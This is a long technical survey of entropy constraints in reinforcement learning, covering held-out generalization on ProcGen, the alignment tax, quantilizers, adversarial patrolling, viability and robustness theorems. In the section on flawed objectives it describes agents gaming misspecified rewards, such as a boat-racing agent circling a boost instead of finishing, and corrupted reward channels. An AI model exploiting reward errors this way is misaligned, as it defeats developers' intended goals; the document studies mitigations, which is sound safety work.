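# When safety constraints on policy entropy improve generalization, and when they harm it

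## Policy entropy, held-out levels and the alignment tax

An entropy constraint requires a trained agent to keep some randomness in its choice of actions. Developers can impose one for safety, for instance to keep an agent from over-optimizing an imperfect objective. The constraint is likely to lower performance in training, since the agent must sometimes take an action that it rates below the best. But trained agents also overfit, meaning they learn habits that work in the situations they trained on and fail in new ones. If randomness weakens those habits, the constraint could improve performance in new situations.

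The agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes its situation, or state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy π(a|s), usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one play of a game level. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

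### Policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are in a given situation:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. Much of the evidence comes from ProcGen, a suite of video games in which agents choose among 15 actions. If every action has probability 1/15, the entropy is at its maximum, ln 15 = 2.708 nats. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compares the entropy of trained agents with this maximum. If one action instead has probability 0.95 and the other fourteen share the remaining 0.05 equally, the dominant action contributes 0.05 nats and the others together contribute 0.28, for a total of 0.33. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of actions, which is 15 in the first case and about 1.4 in the second.

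The formula is computed over action labels, regardless of what the actions do. Keshari found that three of the 15 actions in Miner, a ProcGen game, move the player left. An agent that always goes left but chooses among those three actions with equal probability has a policy entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, even though its behavior has no randomness. Such an agent could satisfy an entropy constraint without losing performance or becoming safer.

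State entropy, unlike policy entropy, measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits over situations. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two. Rewarding policy entropy typically scatters an agent's actions around one dominant route, whereas rewarding state entropy can spread its visits over several good routes. An agent can have high policy entropy but low state entropy. For example, an agent that steps left or right at random spends most of its time near where it started.

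### Bonuses and overrides

The most common way to add randomness is an entropy bonus, which pays the agent for policy entropy during training:

maximize E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

The weight α is called the temperature. At α = 0 the objective is ordinary expected return, and as α grows the best policy becomes more random. Training on this objective is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Because the sum includes entropy at later steps, the agent also gains by reaching situations where acting randomly loses little return.

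Many game-playing agents use a simpler version, which adds the entropy of the current choices to the training loss and leaves future entropy out of the return. *Yahtzee* (2026), a study of agents for the dice game, credits the idea to Williams and Peng (1991). Its agents receive separate bonuses for rolling and for scoring, because the rolling choices tended to collapse early in training, and both bonuses shrink over training. This kind of bonus helps an agent explore but sets no lower limit on the entropy of the finished agent.

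Even a constant temperature α does not fix the amount of randomness. For a single choice, the best policy under the bonus gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), where Q(a) is the action's value. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and α is 0.5, the agent takes the better action 88% of the time, and its entropy is 0.37 nats. If both rewards are ten times larger and the temperature is the same, the agent takes the better action almost always. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, point out that the right temperature is hard to choose in advance because the size of the rewards differs across tasks and changes as the agent improves during training.

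A cruder method is random override, which replaces the agent's choice with a random action with probability ε at each step. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) compared this with a larger entropy bonus. If the override draws evenly from 15 actions and ε is 0.1, the agent acts with at least 0.56 nats of entropy in every situation, even when it is certain of its choice. But the override is as likely to pick a step off a ledge as a harmless hop. Under an entropy bonus, an action's probability falls exponentially with its disadvantage, so the agent acts most randomly where mistakes do little harm.

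### The entropy minimum and its multiplier

An entropy minimum fixes the amount of randomness and lets the temperature vary. Haarnoja and colleagues write it as a constrained problem:

maximize E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ −ln π(aₜ|sₜ) ] ≥ H_min at every step t

The left side of the constraint is the policy entropy, averaged over the situations that the agent reaches at step t. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier α ≥ 0 to the constraint and move it into the objective. For a single step this gives:

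min over α ≥ 0 of max over π of E[ r(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) ] − α H_min

The average of −ln π is the policy entropy, so the expectation is reward plus α times entropy. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that, for a fixed multiplier, the whole expression equals the maximum-entropy objective minus a constant, α H_min, per time step. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so the multiplier is the temperature, and solving the constrained problem means finding the temperature that produces the required entropy.

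Haarnoja and colleagues' soft actor-critic algorithm does this search during training. It keeps adjusting the temperature α in proportion to H_min minus the current entropy, so α rises when the agent is too predictable and falls when it is more random than necessary. The convergence argument assumes convexity, which neural networks violate, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the method works in practice. Because the agent tracks H_min as a target, its entropy may fall below that minimum for stretches of training.

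In the two-action example, the actions are worth 1 and 0 and the minimum entropy is 0.5 nats, so the agent can take the better action only about 80% of the time. Its expected reward drops from 1 to 0.8, and the temperature α that yields this policy, which is also the constraint's multiplier, is 1/ln 4, or about 0.72. Multiplying the rewards by ten leaves the policy unchanged but raises the temperature to 7.2. With the original rewards, raising the minimum by 0.01 nats lowers expected reward by about 0.007. The final value of α therefore estimates how much a slightly stricter constraint would reduce training return, but it gives no information about return in new situations.

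A constraint binds when the agent would do better without it. In a fully observed task, some deterministic policy always achieves the highest return, which is why Haarnoja and colleagues expect the entropy minimum to bind in most cases. The constraint is slack, with α at zero, when the agent can meet it without losing return. This happens when enough actions are equally good or have identical effects, as with the leftward moves in Miner. It can also happen when the agent cannot observe everything that matters, because the best available policy may then be random. Whether an unfamiliar level puts an agent in that position is one of the central questions of the subject.

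The effect of an entropy minimum also depends heavily on whether it applies on average or in each situation. Haarnoja and colleagues chose the average so that the agent could stay nearly deterministic where good and bad actions clearly differ. An average of 0.5 nats permits 1 nat in half of all situations and none in the other half. Requiring 0.5 nats in every situation is much stricter, because the agent must then act with some randomness even at the edge of a cliff.

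(Soft actor-critic was designed for robots with continuous actions, where an integral replaces the sum in the entropy formula and the result can be negative. Its entropy settings do not carry over to the scale from 0 to ln N that applies to games.)

### Randomness in training and at deployment

An agent trained under an entropy minimum need not act randomly afterwards, because whoever tests or deploys it chooses how it selects actions. It can draw each action from its policy (the sampled rule) or always take the most probable action (the greedy rule). Under the greedy rule, the policy's entropy no longer shows in the agent's behavior. Haarnoja and colleagues sampled actions during training but used the mean action in evaluation, which is roughly the continuous counterpart of the greedy rule.

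If the safety case depends on the agent acting randomly in deployment, the greedy rule removes the safety measure. A greedy test can still show whether training with more entropy taught the agent better preferences, but it doesn't measure the constrained agent's score. Sampling is the norm in the ProcGen literature. Keshari examined the released code of twelve projects and found that all eleven that test on held-out levels sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents. Nine of them don't explicitly choose a rule in their evaluation code, even though switching rules can raise or lower the measured return.

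### ProcGen and held-out levels

Procedural generation means creating game content with an algorithm instead of by hand. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, used it to build ProcGen's 16 games. In CoinRun the player runs past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin. In Heist the player collects keys to open the locks around a gem. A number called a seed determines each level, including its layout and the placement of objects, and each game has a practically unlimited supply of levels. Researchers can therefore train an agent on some levels and test it on others from the same generator.

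Under the recommended protocol, the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode. It is then tested on levels drawn from the full distribution, with no further learning. The training levels are such a tiny part of that distribution that nearly every test level is held out, meaning the agent never trained on it. Some researchers instead set aside a fixed group of levels for testing; Keshari used 100.

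The benchmark's games respond deterministically to the player's actions, so an agent can succeed on a training level by memorizing a sequence of moves. Random actions disrupt this strategy. The default training setup already includes an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, so experiments usually compare different amounts of forced randomness and seldom include a condition with none.

The generalization gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a small gap need not mean good performance, since a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero. This is especially relevant to entropy constraints, which push a policy toward randomness. If a constraint changes an agent's returns from 9 in training and 6 on held-out levels to 5 on both,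 the gap disappears but the agent performs worse. A better measure of success is held-out return, compared with the return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels.

### Robustness and generalization

Theoretical arguments for entropy mostly concern robustness, which is easy to confuse with generalization. A robust policy does well in the worst case. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, state the aim as a contest in which an adversary alters the rewards r or the dynamics p, meaning the way the world responds to actions:

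Robustness: maximize over π the minimum, over p and r in the robust set, of expected return

Generalization: maximize over π the average, over new levels, of expected return

The robust set contains the alterations the adversary may choose from. Eysenbach and Levine separate the two problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also separate them in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they seek a policy that performs well in the average environment.

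The agent with the best average return on new levels may not have the best worst-case return. If one agent scores 10 on nine of ten new levels and 0 on the last, and another scores 6 on all ten, the first has the better average (9 against 6) but the second has the better worst case (6 against 0). If every new level lies within the robust set, the average return cannot fall below the guaranteed worst-case return. But that guaranteed return may be far lower than what an unconstrained agent would earn, and a new maze may not resemble any alteration in the set. Eysenbach and Levine proved a worst-case guarantee for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Showing that the method improves generalization would also require showing that this guarantee leads to a higher average return on held-out levels.

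### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance that come from building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one (LessWrong, *alignment tax*). The tax is negative if the safety measure improves performance, but whether any real measure does so is disputed.

For an entropy minimum, the relevant alignment tax is what Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, calls the performance tax, the loss in performance relative to an unaligned baseline. The question is whether an agent using its deployment action rule earns a higher average return on held-out levels with an entropy minimum than without one, and which conditions make it earn less.

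## Why safety might require randomness, and how much

Whether an entropy minimum works as a safety measure depends on what the randomness is for. Developers may want to keep an agent from exploiting errors in its reward, stop an adversary from predicting the agent's moves, or keep the agent away from states where few safe actions remain. Each aim requires controlling a different quantity, and policy entropy is at best a proxy for it. There are also some safety reasons to want less randomness.

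### Limiting the optimization of a flawed objective

The training reward is usually an approximation of what the developers want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learned to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. It drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost over and over, and never finished the race. The harder an agent optimizes an approximate reward, the more likely it is to find an action that scores well only because the reward is wrong.

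Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an agent that optimizes less hard. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how it works. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a determined search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

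The safety bound takes two steps. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's probability. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer divides the base probabilities by q so that they sum to one. Actions below the cutoff get zero, and an action that straddles it gets whatever probability is left over. For every action, therefore:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the action's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the stated objective leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over actions gives:

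Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Developers do not need to know what the hidden costs are, only that actions drawn from the base distribution rarely incur them.

Suppose there are 1,000 actions, the base distribution is uniform and q is 0.01. The quantilizer picks each of the top 10 actions with probability 1/10, so its entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Each of those actions is 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected hidden cost is at most 100 times as high. If one action is a disaster with a cost of 1 and the rest are harmless, the expected cost is 0.001 under the base distribution. Under the quantilizer, it is 0.1 if the disaster is among the top 10 and zero otherwise. An agent that always takes the top-ranked action has a cost of 1 if the disaster ranks first.

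The best value of q balances lost score against hidden harm. If the 1,000 actions have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the quantilizer's average score is about 1 − q/2, and its guaranteed value after subtracting hidden harm is about 1 − q/2 − 0.001/q. The guaranteed value is 0.895 at q = 0.01 and peaks at 0.955 when q is about 0.045, where the agent picks among roughly 45 actions and has 3.8 nats of entropy. If the base's average harm were 100 times smaller, the best q would leave only four or five actions and about 1.5 nats. The right amount of randomness therefore depends on how much harm the base does on average, and *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate that.

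High entropy alone does not provide this guarantee. Another agent with the same 1,000 actions and the same 2.30 nats of entropy could take the disastrous action 75% of the time and spread the remaining 25% evenly over the other 999. Its expected hidden cost would be 0.75, or 750 times the base's. The quantilizer is safer because it gives no action a probability above 10%, a limit that an entropy minimum does not impose.

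When the base isn't uniform, an entropy minimum can even work against the guarantee. Suppose that people only use five of the 1,000 actions. A policy limited to those five has at most ln 5 = 1.61 nats of entropy, so a minimum of 2.30 nats would force the agent to try actions that no person has taken. Carey restates a theorem of Taylor's that an agent's worst-case loss has no limit if the agent gives any probability to an action that the demonstrations never include.

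*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a related example. One action leads to a state with a true reward just below 1. Many others lead to a corrupt state, where the agent observes a reward of 1 but the true reward is zero. An agent that samples among the seemingly better actions can have very high policy entropy and still end up in the corrupt state almost every time. A quantilizer that chooses at random between the two states, instead of among the actions, reaches the good one half the time.

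They also ran a small grid-world experiment with one corrupt tile and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles, an agent that replaced 10% of its choices with random actions earned an average true reward of 0.01, and an agent that sampled from a softmax policy earned 0.11. Three quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, although their results varied widely from run to run. With only one good tile, their averages fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. By definition, these quantilizers choose a tile at random once, go there and stay. After that choice, their moves can be entirely predictable, so their policy entropy may reflect little of the randomness that protects them.

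Evidence from human demonstrations is mixed. Carey trained quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards by having them imitate the demonstrations that scored highest on those rewards. On all three tasks, they outperformed agents that maximized the flawed reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations at controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation at Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Much of the protection against the flawed rewards evidently came from staying close to what people did.

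The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. At q = 0.01, a harmful action can be 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a harmful pair of successive actions can be 10,000 times as likely. Over a game level lasting hundreds of steps, a bound on each step gives almost no guarantee for the whole episode. The agent would have to quantilize over complete policies, which requires a trusted distribution over policies.

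### Unpredictability to an adversary

A guard who walks the same route every night is easy to avoid. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006), in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, studied this problem for patrol drones. They assume that the adversary knows the drone's policy and can estimate its current state, so only the random draw of the next action remains hidden. Since they know nothing else about the adversary, they make the policy as random as the mission allows:

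maximize the weighted entropy of π subject to expected reward ≥ E_min

The weighted entropy is the sum of the policy's entropy in each state, multiplied by how often the drone visits that state. Developers can fix the reward and maximize this entropy, or set an entropy minimum and maximize the reward. As long as more of one means less of the other, both methods lead to the same set of best tradeoffs. If developers fix the reward, they know the performance loss in advance but not how unpredictable the agent will be.

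An adversary who can ask only yes-or-no questions about the drone's next action needs, on average, at least as many questions as the policy's entropy in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). Paruchuri and colleagues simulated ten patrol problems with 28 to 40 regions each. When the drone could give up none of its maximum reward, its policy was deterministic. Once it could give up about half, three of the four methods reached the maximum weighted entropy, 8.89. At a weighted entropy of 8, the adversary needed about nine questions on average.

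Randomness lowers reward more for a team than for a single agent. In one scenario, two drones that cannot communicate must shoot at the same landmine, and they incur a large penalty if one shoots left and the other right. Over three time steps, the team reached a weighted entropy of 3.62 when it could give up half its reward, but only 1.06 when it had to keep 90%. In another test, dividing the penalty for miscoordination by 12 raised one team's entropy from 1.87 to 2.53 at the same required reward.

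Maximum entropy is a sensible choice when the adversary's aims are unknown, but a less random policy can be safer when they are known. Suppose a guard can watch one of two gates, and an attack on an unwatched gate causes a loss of 9 at gate A and 1 at gate B. If the guard picks a gate by coin flip, the entropy is 0.69 nats and an attack on gate A causes an expected loss of 4.5. If the guard watches gate A 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats and the expected loss is 0.9 whichever gate the attacker chooses.

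Later work on patrols therefore models the adversary more closely. John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game*, point out that the best random route depends on the adversary model, and they allow defenses to differ from place to place. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, in *Coordinating randomized policies for increasing security of agent systems*, choose between two approaches depending on what they know about the adversary. If an attack takes a known amount of time, the guard can maximize the worst-case probability of arriving before it ends. *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting* (2026) describes both this probability and return-time entropy, which measures how unpredictable the intervals between visits to a site are. *Random Walks with Traversal Costs* (2026) argues that the variability of a guard's return times matters more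 in practice than the entropy of the route.

An entropy minimum serves this purpose only if the agent samples its actions in deployment. It must also apply in the states where an adversary can do harm, since a minimum on the average over all states could leave those states predictable. Paruchuri and colleagues also allow dropping the requirement in states the adversary cannot target.

### Keeping safe options open

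Randomness can also change where an agent chooses to go. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, consider an agent that must never enter certain failure states. They call an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. A safe policy chooses only among viable actions, which limits its entropy in each state:

H(π(·|s)) ≤ ln(number of viable actions in s)

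In open space, where all four moves are safe, a safe agent can have up to ln 4 = 1.39 nats of entropy. Beside a cliff, where one move is fatal, it can have at most ln 3 = 1.10 nats. If the agent receives a bonus for entropy at every future step, walking along the edge reduces that bonus. Entering cells from which it is likely to reach the edge also reduces the bonus slightly.

They show this in a grid world with a fenced cliff. The cliff occupies the middle of the bottom row, between the agent's starting corner and a target area along the right side. Each step outside the target carries a penalty of 1, and the fence removes any move that would take the agent over the edge. As the temperature α rises, the agent's most probable path moves farther from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. When the agent maximizes entropy alone, its most probable path from the left side leads to the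 top-left corner instead of the target.

Real environments rarely block unviable actions, and the agent may not know which actions are viable. Massiani and colleagues therefore penalize failure instead. Without an entropy bonus, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy exactly safe. With a bonus, no finite penalty can make it exactly safe, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. But they prove that a large enough penalty makes each unviable action as improbable as the developer wants and brings the policy as close as desired to the one that would be optimal if unviable actions were blocked. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in every viable state is safe.

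The penalty has to grow with the temperature, α. If a safe and a fatal action are otherwise equal, a penalty of 10 makes the fatal one about 22,000 times less likely than the safe one at α = 1, but only about 7 times less likely at α = 5. In the unfenced grid world, an agent that falls off the cliff stays there forever but still receives the full entropy bonus, because all four moves have the same effect. Ending the episode at failure removes this bonus, which acts as an additional penalty that scales with the temperature.

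Massiani and colleagues then tested whether avoiding danger protects an agent from disturbances. They trained soft actor-critic agents without noise at ten fixed temperatures (α), with 25 random seeds each. In testing, they added random noise to each agent's most probable action. One task rewarded the agent for leaning a pendulum toward 40 degrees, an angle it could not hold, and counted 90 degrees as failure. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright. With noise of up to half the maximum control force, agents trained at α = 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, compared with essentially 100% for those trained at α = 0.5.

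The Hopper robot showed a similar but less regular pattern. With noise of up to half the control range, the success rate rose from 31% at α = 0.1 to 95% at α = 0.9, then fell to 83% at α = 1.0. Results differed greatly between training runs. At high temperatures, some agents learned to hop slowly, while others stayed upright by standing still instead of hopping. On both tasks, the agents gained safety under disturbance but lost performance in normal conditions, where return fell as the temperature rose.

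The theorem guarantees safety only for a greedy agent, which always takes the policy's most probable action. An agent that samples from the same policy will sometimes take a fatal action. The theorem also assumes no noise, so the only evidence for robustness to noise comes from the experiments. Robustness here means continuing to avoid failure, which differs from its meaning in the worst-case return theorems.

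Massiani and colleagues set the temperature directly, but warn that a high temperature or an entropy minimum can put parts of the environment out of reach and keep the agent from completing its task. An entropy minimum that applies in every state can also make the agent unsafe. Beside the cliff, no safe policy can have more than 1.10 nats of entropy, so a minimum of 1.2 nats would force the agent to risk falling. A minimum on average entropy avoids this conflict if the agent can have enough entropy in open space to offset the lower entropy beside the cliff.

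### The case for low entropy

Many safety cases depend on knowing what an agent will do. If the agent and its environment are both deterministic, one run from a given starting point shows what will happen every time the agent starts there. The same test shows only one of many possible outcomes if the agent samples its actions.

Rare actions are especially hard to catch in testing. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action with probability one in a million at each step. A hundred test runs of 1,000 steps each would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Over a billion steps of deployment, however, the agent would take that action about 1,000 times. Sampling from a softmax policy always carries some of this risk, because every action has a positive probability. The greedy rule eliminates the risk if the most probable action is always permitted.

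Predictability also helps anyone who works with the agent. The drones that shot in different directions failed because neither could anticipate the other's random choice, and a human operator could have the same problem. An entropy minimum rules out the deterministic policies that would be easiest to test and coordinate with.

### Hard limits on allowed actions

Developers can forbid specific actions and still let the agent choose randomly among the rest. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rule that marks each action as allowed or forbidden in each state. The agent can propose any action, and a separate component replaces any forbidden proposal with the nearest allowed action. When the method estimates future value, it removes the forbidden actions, rescales the remaining probabilities and computes entropy from them. For example, if a policy gives four actions probabilities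 of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the last action is forbidden, the others become 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.06 nats, just below the maximum of 1.10 for three actions.

On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, the full system's mean normalized score was 45% higher than that of earlier methods that also combine recorded and live experience. This does not show that the hard limit caused the gain, because Cai and colleagues also changed how the agent samples its training data. Their safety guarantee depends on a rule that correctly identifies every dangerous action, including any that makes failure unavoidable several steps later. Developers who can write such a rule can use it to block those actions directly, so they no longer need a penalty large enough to offset the entropy bonus.

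*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) also treats entropy and safety as separate quantities. The agent explores by maximizing entropy, spreading its visits over states and actions as evenly as possible, while a constraint provides safety by keeping a safety cost below a limit or the policy close to a reference policy.

A policy can satisfy both an entropy minimum and a hard limit if enough allowed actions remain. A minimum that applies in every state cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of allowed actions in the most restricted state, so it must be zero if any state allows only one action.

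| Safety reason | Quantity to constrain | Does an entropy minimum deliver it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit optimization of a flawed objective | Each action's probability relative to a trusted base | No. Even with a uniform base, one harmful action can remain very likely. |
| Be unpredictable to an adversary | Worst-case loss to the adversary, or entropy where attacks are possible if its aims are unknown | Partly, if the agent samples its actions and the minimum applies in the vulnerable states. |
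| Keep safe options open | Future entropy over viable actions, with a failure penalty or a fence | Partly, if the penalty is large enough, but too high a minimum can block the task or force unsafe actions. |
| Make behavior predictable and testable | A maximum on entropy, or the greedy rule in deployment | No. It pushes the other way unless the agent is greedy in deployment. |
| Never take forbidden actions | The set of allowed actions in each state | No, but the two can coexist if enough actions are allowed. |

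## What the robustness theorems guarantee

Eysenbach and Levine proved their worst-case guarantee in two theorems, one for changes to the reward and one for changes to the dynamics. In both, an adversary sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst change in the robust set. A predictable agent does badly because the adversary knows which action to make worse.

### Changes to the reward

Let r be the training reward and r̃ the altered one. For a single state and a temperature of 1, the robust set contains every r̃ that satisfies:

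ln Σₐ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

ε limits how much the adversary can change the rewards. Large cuts reach this limit quickly, because cutting an action's reward by 3 adds about 20 to the sum, whereas raising it by 3 adds only 0.05. In a task with many states, the limit applies to the average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few of them.

The first theorem (4.1) states that an agent's worst-case return over this set equals its maximum-entropy objective, which is its expected return plus its policy entropy. The proof rewrites the problem in terms of the cuts, Δ(a) = r(a) − r̃(a). The adversary wants to make the average cut as large as possible, and the proof replaces its budget with a price:

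minimize over Δ: −Σₐ π(a) Δ(a) + ln Σₐ exp(Δ(a))

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(a) = ln π(a), apart from a constant that has no effect. At that point the expression equals −Σₐ π(a) ln π(a), the policy entropy. This holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest maximum-entropy objective also has the best worst case.

The result looks odd because the "worst-case" return is higher than the ordinary return. The adversary replaces the reward r(a) with r(a) − ln π(a), and −ln π(a) is never negative, so the adversary can only raise rewards. These new rewards use a budget of zero. Leaving every reward unchanged would require a budget of ln A, where A is the number of actions, so the original reward lies outside the zero-budget set. In this form, the theorem guarantees nothing about the reward that the agent trained on.

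Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, trace this problem to the way the theorem measures entropy. They compare the policy with the uniform policy instead, which subtracts the constant α ln A from the objective. Ashlag and colleagues use the same normalization and include both the temperature and the budget:

Robust set: α ln[ (1/A) Σₐ exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/α) ] ≤ ε

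Worst-case reward = expected reward − α(ln A − H(π)) − ε

Unchanged rewards now count as zero change, so the training reward is always in the set. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it changes which rewards the guarantee covers. It also reverses the effect of temperature. The normalized set grows as the temperature rises, whereas Eysenbach and Levine found, to their surprise, that their set shrinks.

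### A two-armed bandit

Suppose an agent chooses once between two arms with rewards of 2 and 1. The temperature is 1 and the adversary has no extra budget (ε = 0). The maximum-entropy policy chooses the arms with probabilities proportional to e² and e¹, or 73% and 27%, so its average reward is 1.73.

With two arms, the adversary's cuts must satisfy:

exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) ≤ 2

The adversary does the most damage by setting exp(Δ) for each arm to twice the probability that the agent plays it. For the better arm, Δ₁ = ln(2 × 0.731) = 0.38. For the other, Δ₂ = ln(2 × 0.269) = −0.62, so the adversary raises that arm's reward. The altered rewards are 2 − 0.38 = 1.62 and 1 + 0.62 = 1.62. Because they are equal, the agent cannot gain by changing its policy.

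If the agent always plays the better arm, the adversary can cut that arm's reward by almost ln 2 ≈ 0.69, as long as it raises the other arm's reward enough to stay within the limit. The raise doesn't help the agent, because the agent never plays the other arm.

| Policy | Expected reward in training | Adversary's rewards | Worst-case expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better arm | 2.00 | 1.31 and arbitrarily high | 1.31 |
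| Maximum entropy (73% and 27%) | 1.73 | 1.62 and 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Even split | 1.50 | 2 and 1 (unchanged) | 1.50 |

Randomizing lowers the agent's training reward by 0.27 and raises its worst-case reward by 0.31. The adversary does not lower the even split's reward, but that reward is already below 1.62.

The gain depends on the temperature α. At α = 0.1, the adversary can cut a reward by at most 0.07, and the maximum-entropy policy almost always plays the better arm. Its worst-case reward exceeds the deterministic policy's by less than 0.00001.

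The same formula applies to an entropy minimum. With 15 actions, an adversary can lower a deterministic policy's reward by up to 2.71α per step, where α is the constraint's multiplier, but it can lower the reward of a policy with an average entropy of 1 nat by at most 1.71α. If the constraint is slack, α is zero, and the zero-budget set contains only rewards at least as high as the training reward for every action. The guarantee also assumes that the agent samples its actions, so it doesn't cover a greedy agent, which is like the player who always pulls the better arm.

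### Related equivalences

The link between entropy and worst cases is older than these theorems. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) credit Grünwald and Dawid with showing that the maximum-entropy distribution also solves a worst-case prediction problem. Eysenbach and Levine extended the idea to reinforcement learning and introduced the bandit with rewards of 2 and 1. Brekelmans and colleagues list other versions by Ortega and Lee (2014), who analyzed single decisions, and Husain and colleagues (2021), who covered any convex penalty on the policy.

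Brekelmans and colleagues' version also covers a KL penalty, which penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy. The robust set then weights each action by its probability under the reference. The adversary can cut an action's reward by up to 4.6α if the reference takes that action 1% of the time, but by only up to about 0.1α if the reference takes it 90% of the time. An entropy bonus is the special case with a uniform reference.

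One computed example of the adversary's rewards uses a small grid world with a prize worth 5 and a penalty of 1 for entering water. When the agent is next to the prize, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping toward it and raises the reward for stepping toward the water. The robust set consists of such paired changes, which need not resemble the mistakes developers make when they write a reward.

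Many of the rewards in the set are also redundant. Adding 0.5 to the reward for every action in the bandit, for example, doesn't change the best policy. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) remove this redundancy by keeping one reward from each group of rewards that rank all policies identically. They prove that the exact equivalence still holds for both entropy and KL penalties.

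Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that the ordinary entropy method can be far from robust. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, agents trained with entropy on the correct reward averaged a return of 2,862. When the researchers added large random shifts to the training reward, which could make it reward walking backward, the agents averaged −260 on the correct reward. Removing the redundant part of the reward raised this only to −188.

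Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any collection of rewards, some training reward makes the maximum-entropy policy the best worst-case policy for that collection. Developers who know which rewards they are worried about can therefore look for the matching training reward. Finding it exactly requires already knowing the best worst-case policy, so Eysenbach and Levine tested an approximation on ten bandits, each with five arms and five possible rewards. The approximation reached 91% of the best achievable worst-case reward on average, compared with 60% for choosing arms uniformly at random.

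### Changes to the dynamics

The second theorem (4.2) covers altered dynamics p̃, under which the same action can lead to different states. At each step, the cost of the alteration is:

ln Σ p(s′|s, a) / p̃(s′|s, a), summed over all actions a and next states s′

The penalty is high if the adversary makes a common transition rare, and infinite if it makes a possible transition impossible. The robust set contains all dynamics whose total penalty over an episode, averaged over the agent's training behavior, is at most ε.

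To get a guarantee for a reward r, developers must train the agent on a different reward, which Eysenbach and Levine call pessimistic:

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a)

T is the number of steps in an episode, and H(s′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes the agent risk-averse. The entropy term rewards the agent for visiting states where the outcome is already random, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. Developers need to know the dynamics to compute this term, but they can drop it if the randomness is the same everywhere.

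The proof turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward:

1. It writes the return under the new dynamics as a reweighted return under the old ones. Each episode's weight is the product of the ratios p̃/p along the way.
2. It takes logarithms. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the product becomes a sum, and each ln(p̃/p) acts like a change to that step's reward.
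3. It applies the argument from the reward theorem, this time to the action and the next state together. The worst change in reward becomes an entropy term.

The resulting bound is:

Worst-case return ≥ exp( E[ Σₜ r̄(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ] + ln T − ε )

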